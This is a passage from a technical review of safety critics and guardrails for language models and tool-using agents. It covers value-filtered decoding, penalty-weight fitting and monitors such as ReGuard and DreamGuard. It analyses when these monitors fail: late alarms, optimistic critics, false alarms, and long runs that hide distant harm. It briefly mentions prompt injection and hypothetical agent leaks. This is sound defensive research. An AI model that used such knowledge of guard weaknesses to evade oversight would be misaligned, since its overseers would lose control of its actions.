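Here π(y | s) is the base model's probability for token y, and Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens. Of all policies that never choose a forbidden token, this one is closest to the base model in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

Many earlier methods instead use exponential weighting, which makes harmful tokens less likely but does not remove them:

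π_λ(y | s) is proportional to π(y | s) × exp(−λ × Q_h(s, y))

Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked car, and the model has written "You could". The table shows the probability of each next word under both rules.

| Next word | Predicted harm | Base model | Filter with limit 0.5 | Weighting, λ = 2 | Weighting, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| force | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.003 |
| call | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
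| check | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| contact | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The filter lowers the average predicted harm from 0.41 to 0.12 and keeps "call" twice as likely as "check". With a weight of 2, "force" still has a 24% chance. A weight of 10 almost eliminates "force" but also makes "contact" twice as likely as "check", although "check" was more likely under the base model and both are well within the limit.

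To avoid scoring the whole vocabulary, the filter samples tokens from the base model, as SQRL samples actions. It draws one token and, if that one fails, up to 39 more. If none passes, it picks the least harmful one.

One word can change the rest of a response. In an example from Einbinder and colleagues, a user asks how to open all the fire hydrants in town. The base model writes that tampering with hydrants is usually illegal without "permission" and then gives a step-by-step guide. The filtered text is identical up to that word, but uses "authorization" instead and then advises against the idea.

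### Why exact filtering cannot reduce safety

If the predictions are exact, filtering never makes the finished response less safe on average. Einbinder and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the end. The predicted harm of a partial response is the average of the predicted harm after each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. If that average is at or below d, every token the filter removes has predicted harm above the average, because it is above d, so removing it can only lower the average. The same argument applies at every later token. If the prompt has predicted harm above d, the first permitted token brings it down to d or less.

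The whole response therefore has a probability of at most d of being unsafe. Small permitted risks don't add up here as they did for the robot that crossed ten car parks, because each prediction already includes the risk from all later tokens. After the first token, at least one permitted token always exists, because predictions that average at most d cannot all be above d. Neither result is certain when the predictions are estimates.

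### How often the filter disturbs a safe response

A response that would end safely may still have a predicted harm above d partway through, in which case the filter changes it unnecessarily. Einbinder and colleagues use the odds of harm, Q_h / (1 − Q_h), to bound how often this happens.

Among responses that end safely, these odds behave like a gambler's money in a fair game: on average, the next token leaves them unchanged. By a result called Ville's inequality, such a gambler has at most a 1 in k chance of ever multiplying the starting money by k. If q is the predicted harm of the prompt before the model writes anything, the odds must grow from q / (1 − q) to more than d / (1 − d) before the filter intervenes. For that prompt,

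chance of disturbing a safe response ≤ [q / (1 − q)] × [(1 − d) / d]

For a prompt with q = 0.1, the bound is about 3% when d is 0.8, 11% when d is 0.5, and 44% when d is 0.2. A stricter limit may therefore disturb many more safe responses. For prompts that usually lead to harm, the bound can exceed 100%, which makes it uninformative.

### Tuning the limit when predictions are estimates

The predictions come from a small network that takes the language model's internal state as input. Einbinder and colleagues trained it on 16 or 24 complete responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Another language model labelled the responses as safe or unsafe, and its labels matched the researchers' own judgements on 91.4% of the 280 examples they checked.

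The trained critic was better at ranking responses than at estimating probabilities. It gave the unsafe response a higher predicted harm than the safe one in about 94% to 96% of pairs, but its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by roughly 13 to 20 percentage points on average. A limit of 0.5 on its output therefore does not correspond to a 50% chance of harm.

Conformal tuning avoids this problem by choosing the limit from the critic's own outputs. The steps are:

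1. Collect responses from the base model that turned out to be safe.
2. For each one, record the highest predicted harm at any token.
3. Choose the strictest limit that no more than a set share of these responses exceed.

The designer chooses a target α, the largest acceptable chance of disturbing a safe response. With α at 5% and 860 safe responses in the tuning set, 42 of them may exceed the limit, slightly less than 5% to allow for the limited sample. The chance of disturbing a new safe response is then at most α, averaged over random draws of the tuning set. This holds however inaccurate the critic is, provided the tuning examples and the new ones come from the same distribution. In the experiments, the measured rate of disturbing safe responses stayed close to α.

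This guarantee does not limit how much harmful text gets through. A poor critic predicts high harm for many safe responses, so tuning sets a loose threshold that lets through more unsafe text. The guarantee can also stop holding when the kinds of prompts people send change.

### Sensitivity to errors in predicted harm

Exponential weighting uses the size of every estimate, so an error in any estimate changes the probabilities. If each estimate is off by at most η, the total variation distance between the resulting distribution and the intended one is at most tanh(λη/2). Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of tokens. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. With η at 0.1, the bound is 0.10 for λ = 2 and 0.46 for λ = 10.

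Errors in predicted harm affect the filter only if they move a token across the limit. In the locked-car example, no predicted harm lies within 0.1 of the limit, so errors of that size change nothing. Errors of 0.25 could make "force" appear to have a harm of 0.45. The filter would then choose it half the time, which changes the distribution over tokens by 0.5 in total variation. For weighting with λ = 2, the bound on this change is 0.24, so the filter is more sensitive than weighting to errors of this size.

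Estimation errors affect the filter most when many tokens are close to the limit. Suppose half the probability is on tokens with a harm of 0.48 and half on tokens with a harm of 0.52. With an error of 0.03, the filter could reject the first half and pass the second, so the actual and intended distributions would have no tokens in common. Tokens are likely to cluster like this whenever the response is near the limit, since one token rarely changes the expected harm much. The consequences may still be mild, because choosing a token with a harm of 0.52 instead of 0.48 adds little risk. If errors are at most η, a token that passes has a true harm of at most d + η.

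Einbinder and colleagues also compared the two rules in an artificial 50-token vocabulary, with errors of 0.05 that always pushed estimates towards the wrong side of the limit. On average, the filter's choices were more likely to end safely than the weighting's, by 0.24 when most tokens were far from the limit and by 0.04 when they clustered near it. The setup favours the filter, because the filter requires every token to meet the limit, while the weighting has to meet it only on average.

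A test with real language models gives less clear support for the filter's robustness. The researchers added random noise to the critic's estimates, up to twice the natural variation within a response. The filter had a higher rate of harmless responses than exponential weighting in 14 of 15 comparisons, but it was already ahead on all three datasets without noise. On one dataset, the filter's rate fell from 93.5% without noise to 87.5% at the highest noise level, while the weighting's rate stayed at 79.5%. The weighting was also very mild, with λ at 0.2. By the formula, even the largest possible difference in predicted harm would change the relative probability of two tokens by only 22%, so noise could have little effect on the weighting.

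### What the filter gains and loses

The next table shows results on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that includes many harmful requests. Without the filter, 84% of responses were harmless. The last column is the share of responses with at least one step at which all 40 sampled tokens failed.

| Target α | Harmless | Helpful | Identical to the base model's response | Needed the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
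| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 1.5% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 9.5% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 68.0% |

At the most cautious target, a 5% chance of disturbing a safe response, the filter did not measurably improve safety. Reaching 93.5% safety required letting the filter disturb up to 45% of safe responses. Raising the target from 65% to 85% did not improve safety and led to frequent use of the fallback.

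The drop in helpfulness is hard to interpret because the judge, a language model, was instructed to count any answer that complied with a request as helpful, even if the request was for help with a crime. Some of the drop is therefore desirable, since a safety filter should reduce compliance with such requests.

The other steering methods in the comparison changed every response. The filter kept text closer to the base model's than any of them did, and its balance of safety and helpfulness was similar or better on two datasets. On the third, PKU-SafeRLHF, it had no advantage in helpfulness.

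Filtering can also make individual responses worse. When a user asked about petrol bombs, the base model declined and suggested safe alternatives, while the filtered response went on to describe how one is made. The proof that filtering improves safety holds only on average and assumes exact predictions, so it doesn't rule out such cases.

### Fitting a penalty weight before use

Many existing methods for steering text accept only a single score, so they need a penalty weight. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate the weight from a small set of prompts instead of tuning it by hand. Their method, LARA, uses the additive score described earlier: score(x, y) is the learned reward of a response y to a prompt x, minus λ times its learned cost. They want the policy that earns the most reward while staying close to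 the base model and keeping average cost within a budget. For a given λ, the best policy chooses each whole response with probability proportional to

π(y | x) × exp(score(x, y) / β)

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to the base model. This is exponential weighting again, applied to whole responses and with reward included.

As λ rises, the average cost under this policy never increases, so a binary search can find the λ at which the cost just meets the budget. Because the base model stays fixed, the search can reweight the same sample of responses for each λ. This avoids the swings that occur when a policy and its penalty weight change together during training.

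The researchers used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. To allow for sampling error, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples and chose a λ near the top of the resulting range. The repeated calculations took about two minutes. The fitted weight was 0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B and 2.0 for Qwen-2.5-3B, under different budgets.

They also prove that the fitted λ approaches the ideal one as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. But the bound is very loose. Even if rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1 and the search covers only values of λ up to 1, the bound applies only with more than nine million responses per prompt. The evidence that 20 responses are enough comes from experiments. For Llama, the table shows the average cost when Best-of-20 used the fitted λ. Costs can be negative, and a lower cost still means less harm.

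| Budget for average cost | Fitted λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

Every achievable budget was met, but the weight λ rose steeply near the limit of what the base model could produce. Tightening the budget from −4.25 to −4.50 raised λ tenfold. A designer guessing the weight would have had little chance of finding the right value there. The budget applies only to the average, so individual responses can still be harmful.

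### Whole responses and single tokens

LARA's weight has an exact meaning only for choosing among whole responses. Applying the same policy one token at a time would require averaging exp(score/β) over every possible continuation, which takes far too much computation. Token-level methods instead take the exponential of one score for the partial text. Suppose β is 1 and a token leads to a final score of 0 or 4 with equal probability. The exact weight for the token is (1 + e⁴)/2, or about 27.8, while the exponential of the average score is e², or about 7.4. Chittepu and colleagues therefore describe the fitted λ as a heuristic when it is used for single tokens.

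Among the methods that leave Llama unchanged, Best-of-20 with the fitted penalty weight best balanced helpfulness and harmlessness, according to learned reward and cost models on 1,024 test prompts. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, which retrains the model, and nearly as harmless. Safe-RLHF, which also retrains the model, did better than all of these methods. With no penalty, Best-of-20 produced very harmful responses, and a weight of 2.0 reduced helpfulness while adding little safety.

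The token-level methods reduced harm but were less helpful than the unsteered model. CD-Q, the strongest of them overall, trains a value function to predict the future reward of a partial response. ARGS, which did poorly, scores unfinished text with a reward model trained on finished responses. Chittepu and colleagues attribute CD-Q's lead to this difference.

When GPT-4o-mini rated the same responses, the penalty weight made almost no difference to the ratings for Best-of-20. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned reward and cost models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini merged the two qualities into one and that the separate models are better suited to measuring the trade-off. That is plausible, but the evidence for the fitted weight then depends on learned scores of the same kind that the method optimises.

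## Language-model agents that act over many steps

When a language model only writes text, each token leads to a known next state. An agent that uses tools cannot be certain what state its action will lead to, because a command can fail and a person can ignore advice. The agent also sees only part of the situation; for example, a shopping page shows the cart but not the user's bank balance.

The wording of an action may also reveal little about its effects. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link. The request for the link could be worded the same way if the folder held only harmless files.

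Training a critic is also harder for agents that act over many steps. Researchers can score an unsafe response and then discard it, but if an agent makes a real payment during training, the money is spent. Researchers therefore rely mostly on simulators, recorded runs and mock tools.

### A critic that learns from crashes

Most guardrails for language models classify an output and refuse it if it looks unsafe. Pandya, Bland and colleagues point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) that refusing can itself cause harm. For example, a car heading for an obstacle will hit it if the controller does not steer. Their guardrail, ReGuard, learns a critic and a recovery policy together. They tested it only in simulation.

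In the main test, a language model steers a car through obstacles. The model reads a text description of the car's position, heading and surroundings, then chooses left, straight or right. The car cannot brake. It travels at 10 metres per second with a turning radius of 12 metres, and each choice lasts half a second, or 5 metres. A car heading straight for the edge of the road needs 12 metres to turn parallel to it. If the car is 10 metres from the edge, it is certain to leave the road, but a safety check that covers only the next 5 metres would allow all three choices.

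ReGuard measures harm by outcomes rather than wording. Its harm measure, h, is the negative of the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, so higher values are worse. The critic uses the discounted reachability equation to learn the lowest maximum of h that the agent can achieve over time. In the driving tests, the value counts as safe only if the car can also reach its goal.

The critic and the recovery policy are the same small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. Such a model normally scores each possible next token by how well it continues the text. Training turns these scores into estimates of harm, and the recovery policy picks the token with the lowest estimate. The discount factor is 0.99 between actions and 1 between the tokens of one action, so the length of an action does not affect how much later harm is discounted. When the agent proposes an action with predicted harm above 0,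 the recovery policy replaces it.

The researchers first let each guardrail drive the car by itself:

| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the exact state of the world | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| One-step training, scored against the exact-state guardrail | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step training, scored by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
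| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, prompted | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | 22.8% | 76.8% |

The prompted models also judged danger poorly. GPT-5 rated almost every action unsafe, and Llama rated almost every action safe. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results can't be used to judge what current models can do.

The two one-step guardrails learned from a score for each action, not from later outcomes. One scored highly when it matched the exact-state guardrail's choice, and the other when a language model judged that the action would keep the car safe. The gap between 81.9% and 44.4% therefore reflects the quality of the scores. One-step training can work well if the score already accounts for later consequences, but here such a score had to come from a guardrail that had learned those consequences from the exact state.

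### Warning early enough to recover

Pandya and colleagues then used the guardrails to supervise language models driving in simulation. One baseline was a monitor that learned to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. If it predicted one, it stopped the simulation, although a real car at speed cannot simply be paused. The monitor had the lowest failure rate because a stopped run cannot crash, but its success rate was no higher than that of the unguarded agents.

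Pairing this monitor with the recovery policy that had reached 81.9% by itself still did not improve success substantially, because the monitor often raised the alarm after a crash had become unavoidable. ReGuard, whose critic intervened while the recovery policy could still help, had the highest success rate with every driving model tested.

However, ReGuard's critic was too optimistic about recovery. Its classifications of which situations were recoverable closely matched those of the exact-state guardrail, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.99. But the critic rated as safe 44% of the proposed actions after which ReGuard's own recovery policy failed.

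The two results are compatible because the critic estimates the least harm that any recovery policy could achieve, and the actual recovery policy sometimes does worse. A designer could train a second critic on what happens when the actual policy takes over. That critic would trigger intervention earlier wherever the policy is weak. ReGuard has room to intervene earlier, since it rejected only 1% of the actions from which the best recovery policy could have stayed safe.

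### A shopping cart and a stubborn driver

In the shopping test, an agent has to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout and can remove at most five items. Suppose the cart holds five items at $15 and five at $8, for a total of $115. Removing the five expensive items leaves $40. Removing one cheap item and then four expensive ones leaves $47, still under budget. If the agent starts by removing two cheap items, the lowest total it can reach is $54. The second cheap removal therefore makes the violation unavoidable, even though it lowers the total and the agent still has three removals left.

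ReGuard kept the cart within budget in seven of eight tests, while the untrained version of the same model did so in five. GPT-4o, given only a prompt, also succeeded in seven. Eight carts are too few to show which method is better, but the tie suggests that a capable model may not need a special critic for a familiar task with visible prices.

In the third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to another language model that stood in for a human driver. One version of this driver, the stubborn one, did the opposite of any advice that did not sound urgent. When ReGuard advised only at moments its critic rated as dangerous, the ordinary driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and the stubborn driver's from 26.4% to 41.6%. These moments made up 62% of all steps for the ordinary driver and 72% for the stubborn one.

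Much of that gain may have come from information the driver lacked, because ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering choice. ReGuard only had to persuade the driver to follow it. Comparing ReGuard with the untrained model as adviser shows the effect of training more clearly. With advice at every step, training raised success from 82.4% to 84.9% for the ordinary driver and from 42.9% to 53.3% for the stubborn one, for whom the wording of the advice mattered more.

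ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably reports harmful outcomes, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that one is often unavailable for software agents. ReGuard also learns a single definition of harm, so a user who defines harm differently would need a new guardrail.

### Scoring present hazards and accumulated risk

DreamGuard learns from recorded runs instead. Before each tool call, a world model combines a compact summary of the run so far with the proposed action and predicts the next state. It predicts this state as a list of numbers rather than text, which keeps the average time per decision to about 25 milliseconds. It then uses the prediction to calculate a hazard score, which estimates whether the action would cause harm immediately, and a prefix-risk score, which estimates whether the run is heading towards harm.

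The training labels for prefix risk depend on how many steps an action comes before the first hazardous action in a recorded run. The hazardous action and the one just before it are labeled 1. The actions two and three steps before the hazardous one are labeled 0.51 and 0.26, and all earlier actions are labeled 0. This decay resembles a discount factor of about 0.5 with a cut-off after three steps, which is a very short horizon.

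DreamGuard smooths the prefix-risk scores in two ways, with a running average and with the mean of the most recent scores. It then combines both with the hazard score using a "noisy-or" rule, which gives a high result if any input is high. With equal full weights, inputs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 give

1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.76

The decision has three outcomes:

- **Block**, if the hazard score reaches its threshold.
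- **Hold**, if the combined score reaches a separate threshold. This interrupts the run for a cautious response.
- **Pass**, otherwise.

Lin and colleagues set both thresholds from the highest scores in recorded safe runs, much as conformal tuning sets the limit for value-filtered decoding. They trained and tuned DreamGuard on part of the SafetyDrift data, then tested it on the remaining runs and on three other benchmarks. Those three mostly contain immediate hazards, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The table gives the share of unsafe runs detected, then the share of safe runs with a false alarm. The last column shows whichever of the six other guards detected the most unsafe runs.

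| Benchmark | DreamGuard | Other guard with the highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% / 3.7% | TRACES: 96.3% / 33.3% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% / 29.4% | AgentDoG-1.5: 76.6% / 19.6% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% / 13.6% | PolicyGuard: 54.4% / 1.9% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% / 9.8% | PolicyGuard: 85.1% / 32.5% |

DreamGuard is clearly strongest on SafetyDrift, the only benchmark built around risk that accumulates. But all the rates on that benchmark are multiples of 1/27, which suggests a test set of only about 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. DreamGuard performed worse on data unlike its training set. On AgentDojo, it interrupted almost three in ten harmless runs. AgentDoG-1.5, which mainly judges the current action, detected nearly as many attacks there with fewer false alarms.

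A run counts as detected if the guard intervenes at any point, even after the damage. On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.63 steps ahead. The labels cover only three steps, so some alarms came at steps labelled as having no risk. DreamGuard may have found earlier warning signs, or it may have learned which kinds of task in this dataset tend to end badly. On ASSE-Security, it intervened in advance in only 34.8% of unsafe runs.

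Both scores mattered on ASSE-Security. Removing the hazard score lowered detection from 77.2% to 37.5%. Removing the prefix-risk score raised detection to 83.4%, but false alarms rose from 9.8% to 24.9% and fewer interventions came in advance.

Lin and colleagues also ran DreamGuard alongside a live agent, GPT-5.1, on 100 cases with mock tools and at most six steps each. With DreamGuard, the agent handled 35 of the 48 unsafe cases safely, up from 9 without a guard. It usefully completed 47 of the 52 harmless cases, down from 49. With TS-Guard, which checks each proposed tool call, the agent handled 32 unsafe cases safely and usefully completed the same number of harmless ones.

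A guard without a long-term estimate can do well when the danger is visible in the current context. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to label each proposed tool call as safe or unsafe, using examples in which the same history is followed by either a safe or an unsafe action. On two benchmarks of attacks against agents, the model reduced the attacks' average success rate by 77.3% compared with no guard, while usefulness fell by 2.8 percentage points. For many prompt injections, the main task is to recognise that an action serves the attacker, which does not require a forecast.

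### Looking one step ahead with a prompted score

If a household robot leaves a tap running or a cooker on, the danger can last long after the action that caused it. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested a one-step lookahead on such tasks in a simulator. At each decision, a vision-language model proposed two actions. The method tried each one, restored the simulator to its earlier state and had the same model rate the safety of the result from 0 to 1. The robot then took the action with the higher rating.

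On 32 test tasks, this reduced the completion rate from 65.6% to 21.9%. The number of tasks completed safely fell from one to none. Each decision also took 24 to 30 seconds.

The researchers did not isolate the cause, but there are two likely explanations in how the score works. First, it measures only safety, so turning on a cooker can lower it even when the task is to cook, while staying idle does not. Second, it rates the state after one action, but 244 of the benchmark's 321 safety conditions apply at the end of a task. For example, a picture of a running tap does not show whether the robot will later turn it off.

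Lee and colleagues call the score a learned safety value, but it came from a prompt and not from training on outcomes, so the result is not evidence against trained critics. Their own method trains the robot's model directly. It returns to the step that caused a violation, obtains a safer action there and teaches the model to prefer it. The trained robot completed nine of the 32 tasks safely without a critic running beside it, though its overall completion rate fell slightly, to 59.4%. These results come only from simulators, where an action can be tried and then undone, which is rarely possible with a real cooker or a sent email.

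### Choosing among proposals at every turn

An agent can compare several proposed actions without carrying any of them out. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, had one language model propose N actions at each turn. A second model, the selector, read the history and the proposals and picked the action it judged most likely to make progress, and only that action ran. The 89 test tasks involved real work in a computer terminal, and each version made four attempts at every task. The table averages the results from two selectors.

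| Proposing model | One proposal | Four proposals | Eight proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |

The agents also needed about 40% fewer turns with four proposals and about half as many with eight. The selectors avoided unproductive actions, such as repeating a failed command. Choosing among proposals used roughly four to nine times as many tokens. Part of the gain may come from the selectors' greater ability, since they can solve more than 80% of these tasks themselves.

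The selectors act as critics, but they compare proposals in words and do not output a value for each. The study's mathematics applies to both kinds. Suppose a critic knew the exact Q_r of every proposal, meaning the chance of success if the proposing model took that action and then continued as usual. Always taking the highest-scoring proposal would then never reduce the chance of success. With an imperfect critic, the result depends on the advantage of each selected action:

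advantage = Q_r(s, a) − V_r(s)

An action's advantage is how much it improves on the proposing model's average choice. Without discounting, the change in the overall chance of success equals the expected sum of the advantages during a run. Suppose a critic's choices have an advantage of 0.01 on 80% of turns and −0.05 on the other 20%. The average advantage is 0.8 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.05 = −0.002 per turn. Over 40 turns, this critic lowers the chance of success by 8 percentage points, even though most of its choices are better than the model's average.

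More proposals do not necessarily help, because selection favours those the critic overrates. K2-Horizon did slightly worse with eight proposals than with four, though a difference that small could be chance. The average also covers the states that the improved agent visits, which may differ from those in the critic's training data. The exact Q_r can also undervalue a plan that would succeed only if the critic kept helping, because it is calculated as if the proposing model continues alone. Bhandari and colleagues did not test a critic that outputs scores, so their experiments do not show how large these problems are in practice.

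Better task performance did not clearly make the agents safer. The selectors' instructions mentioned progress but not harm. On 36 harder tasks, another language model flagged risky actions in 3% of K2-Horizon's ordinary runs and about 4% of its runs with a selector. For Qwen, the share was 10% without a selector and about 3% with one. Neither difference was statistically significant. A safety filter would have to remove dangerous proposals before the selector ranked the rest.

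### Longer tasks and longer horizons

Agents are taking on much longer tasks. The evaluation organisation METR measures this with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed this horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates the chart with tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that other ways of handling uncertainty about how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

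METR measures task length by how long skilled people take, not by how many steps an agent takes. The two need not grow together, since the selectors halved the number of turns on the same tasks. But if the number of turns doubled each time task length did, a fixed discount factor would soon make harm at the end of a run negligible in the value estimate. The table starts from 70 turns, about the average for K2-Horizon without a selector. Its last column assumes a guard that wrongly interrupts one safe step in 1,000, independently at each step.

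| Turns in the run | Predicted harm at the start if a violation is certain at the end (γ = 0.99) | Safe runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.49 | 7% |
| 140 | 0.24 | 13% |
| 280 | 0.06 | 24% |
| 560 | 0.004 | 43% |

After three doublings, which would take a year at four months each, the estimate for a violation that is certain to happen would be far below a limit of 0.05. Raising γ to 0.999 would keep the estimate at 0.57, but a consistent error in the training targets could then accumulate to ten times the size. False alarms also increase with run length, so thresholds tuned on short runs, like DreamGuard's, would need retuning for long ones.

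Outcomes also tend to be harder to label in longer tasks. According to Newsroom America, models remain weaker at work that requires judgement, where training is harder because success is difficult to check. Training a safety critic is similarly difficult when nobody can reliably tell whether a long run caused harm.

The horizon a critic needs depends less on the length of the task than on the delay between the last chance to prevent a harm and the harm. An agent that emails a confidential file causes the leak at once, even on the last turn of a week-long project. An agent that deletes the only backup on turn 20 may not need that backup until turn 500. A designer can shorten the delay by counting the deletion itself as the harm, just as a designer can count an order as spending when the agent places it. If annotators instead marked the hazard on turn 500, DreamGuard's labels would reach back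 only to turn 497.
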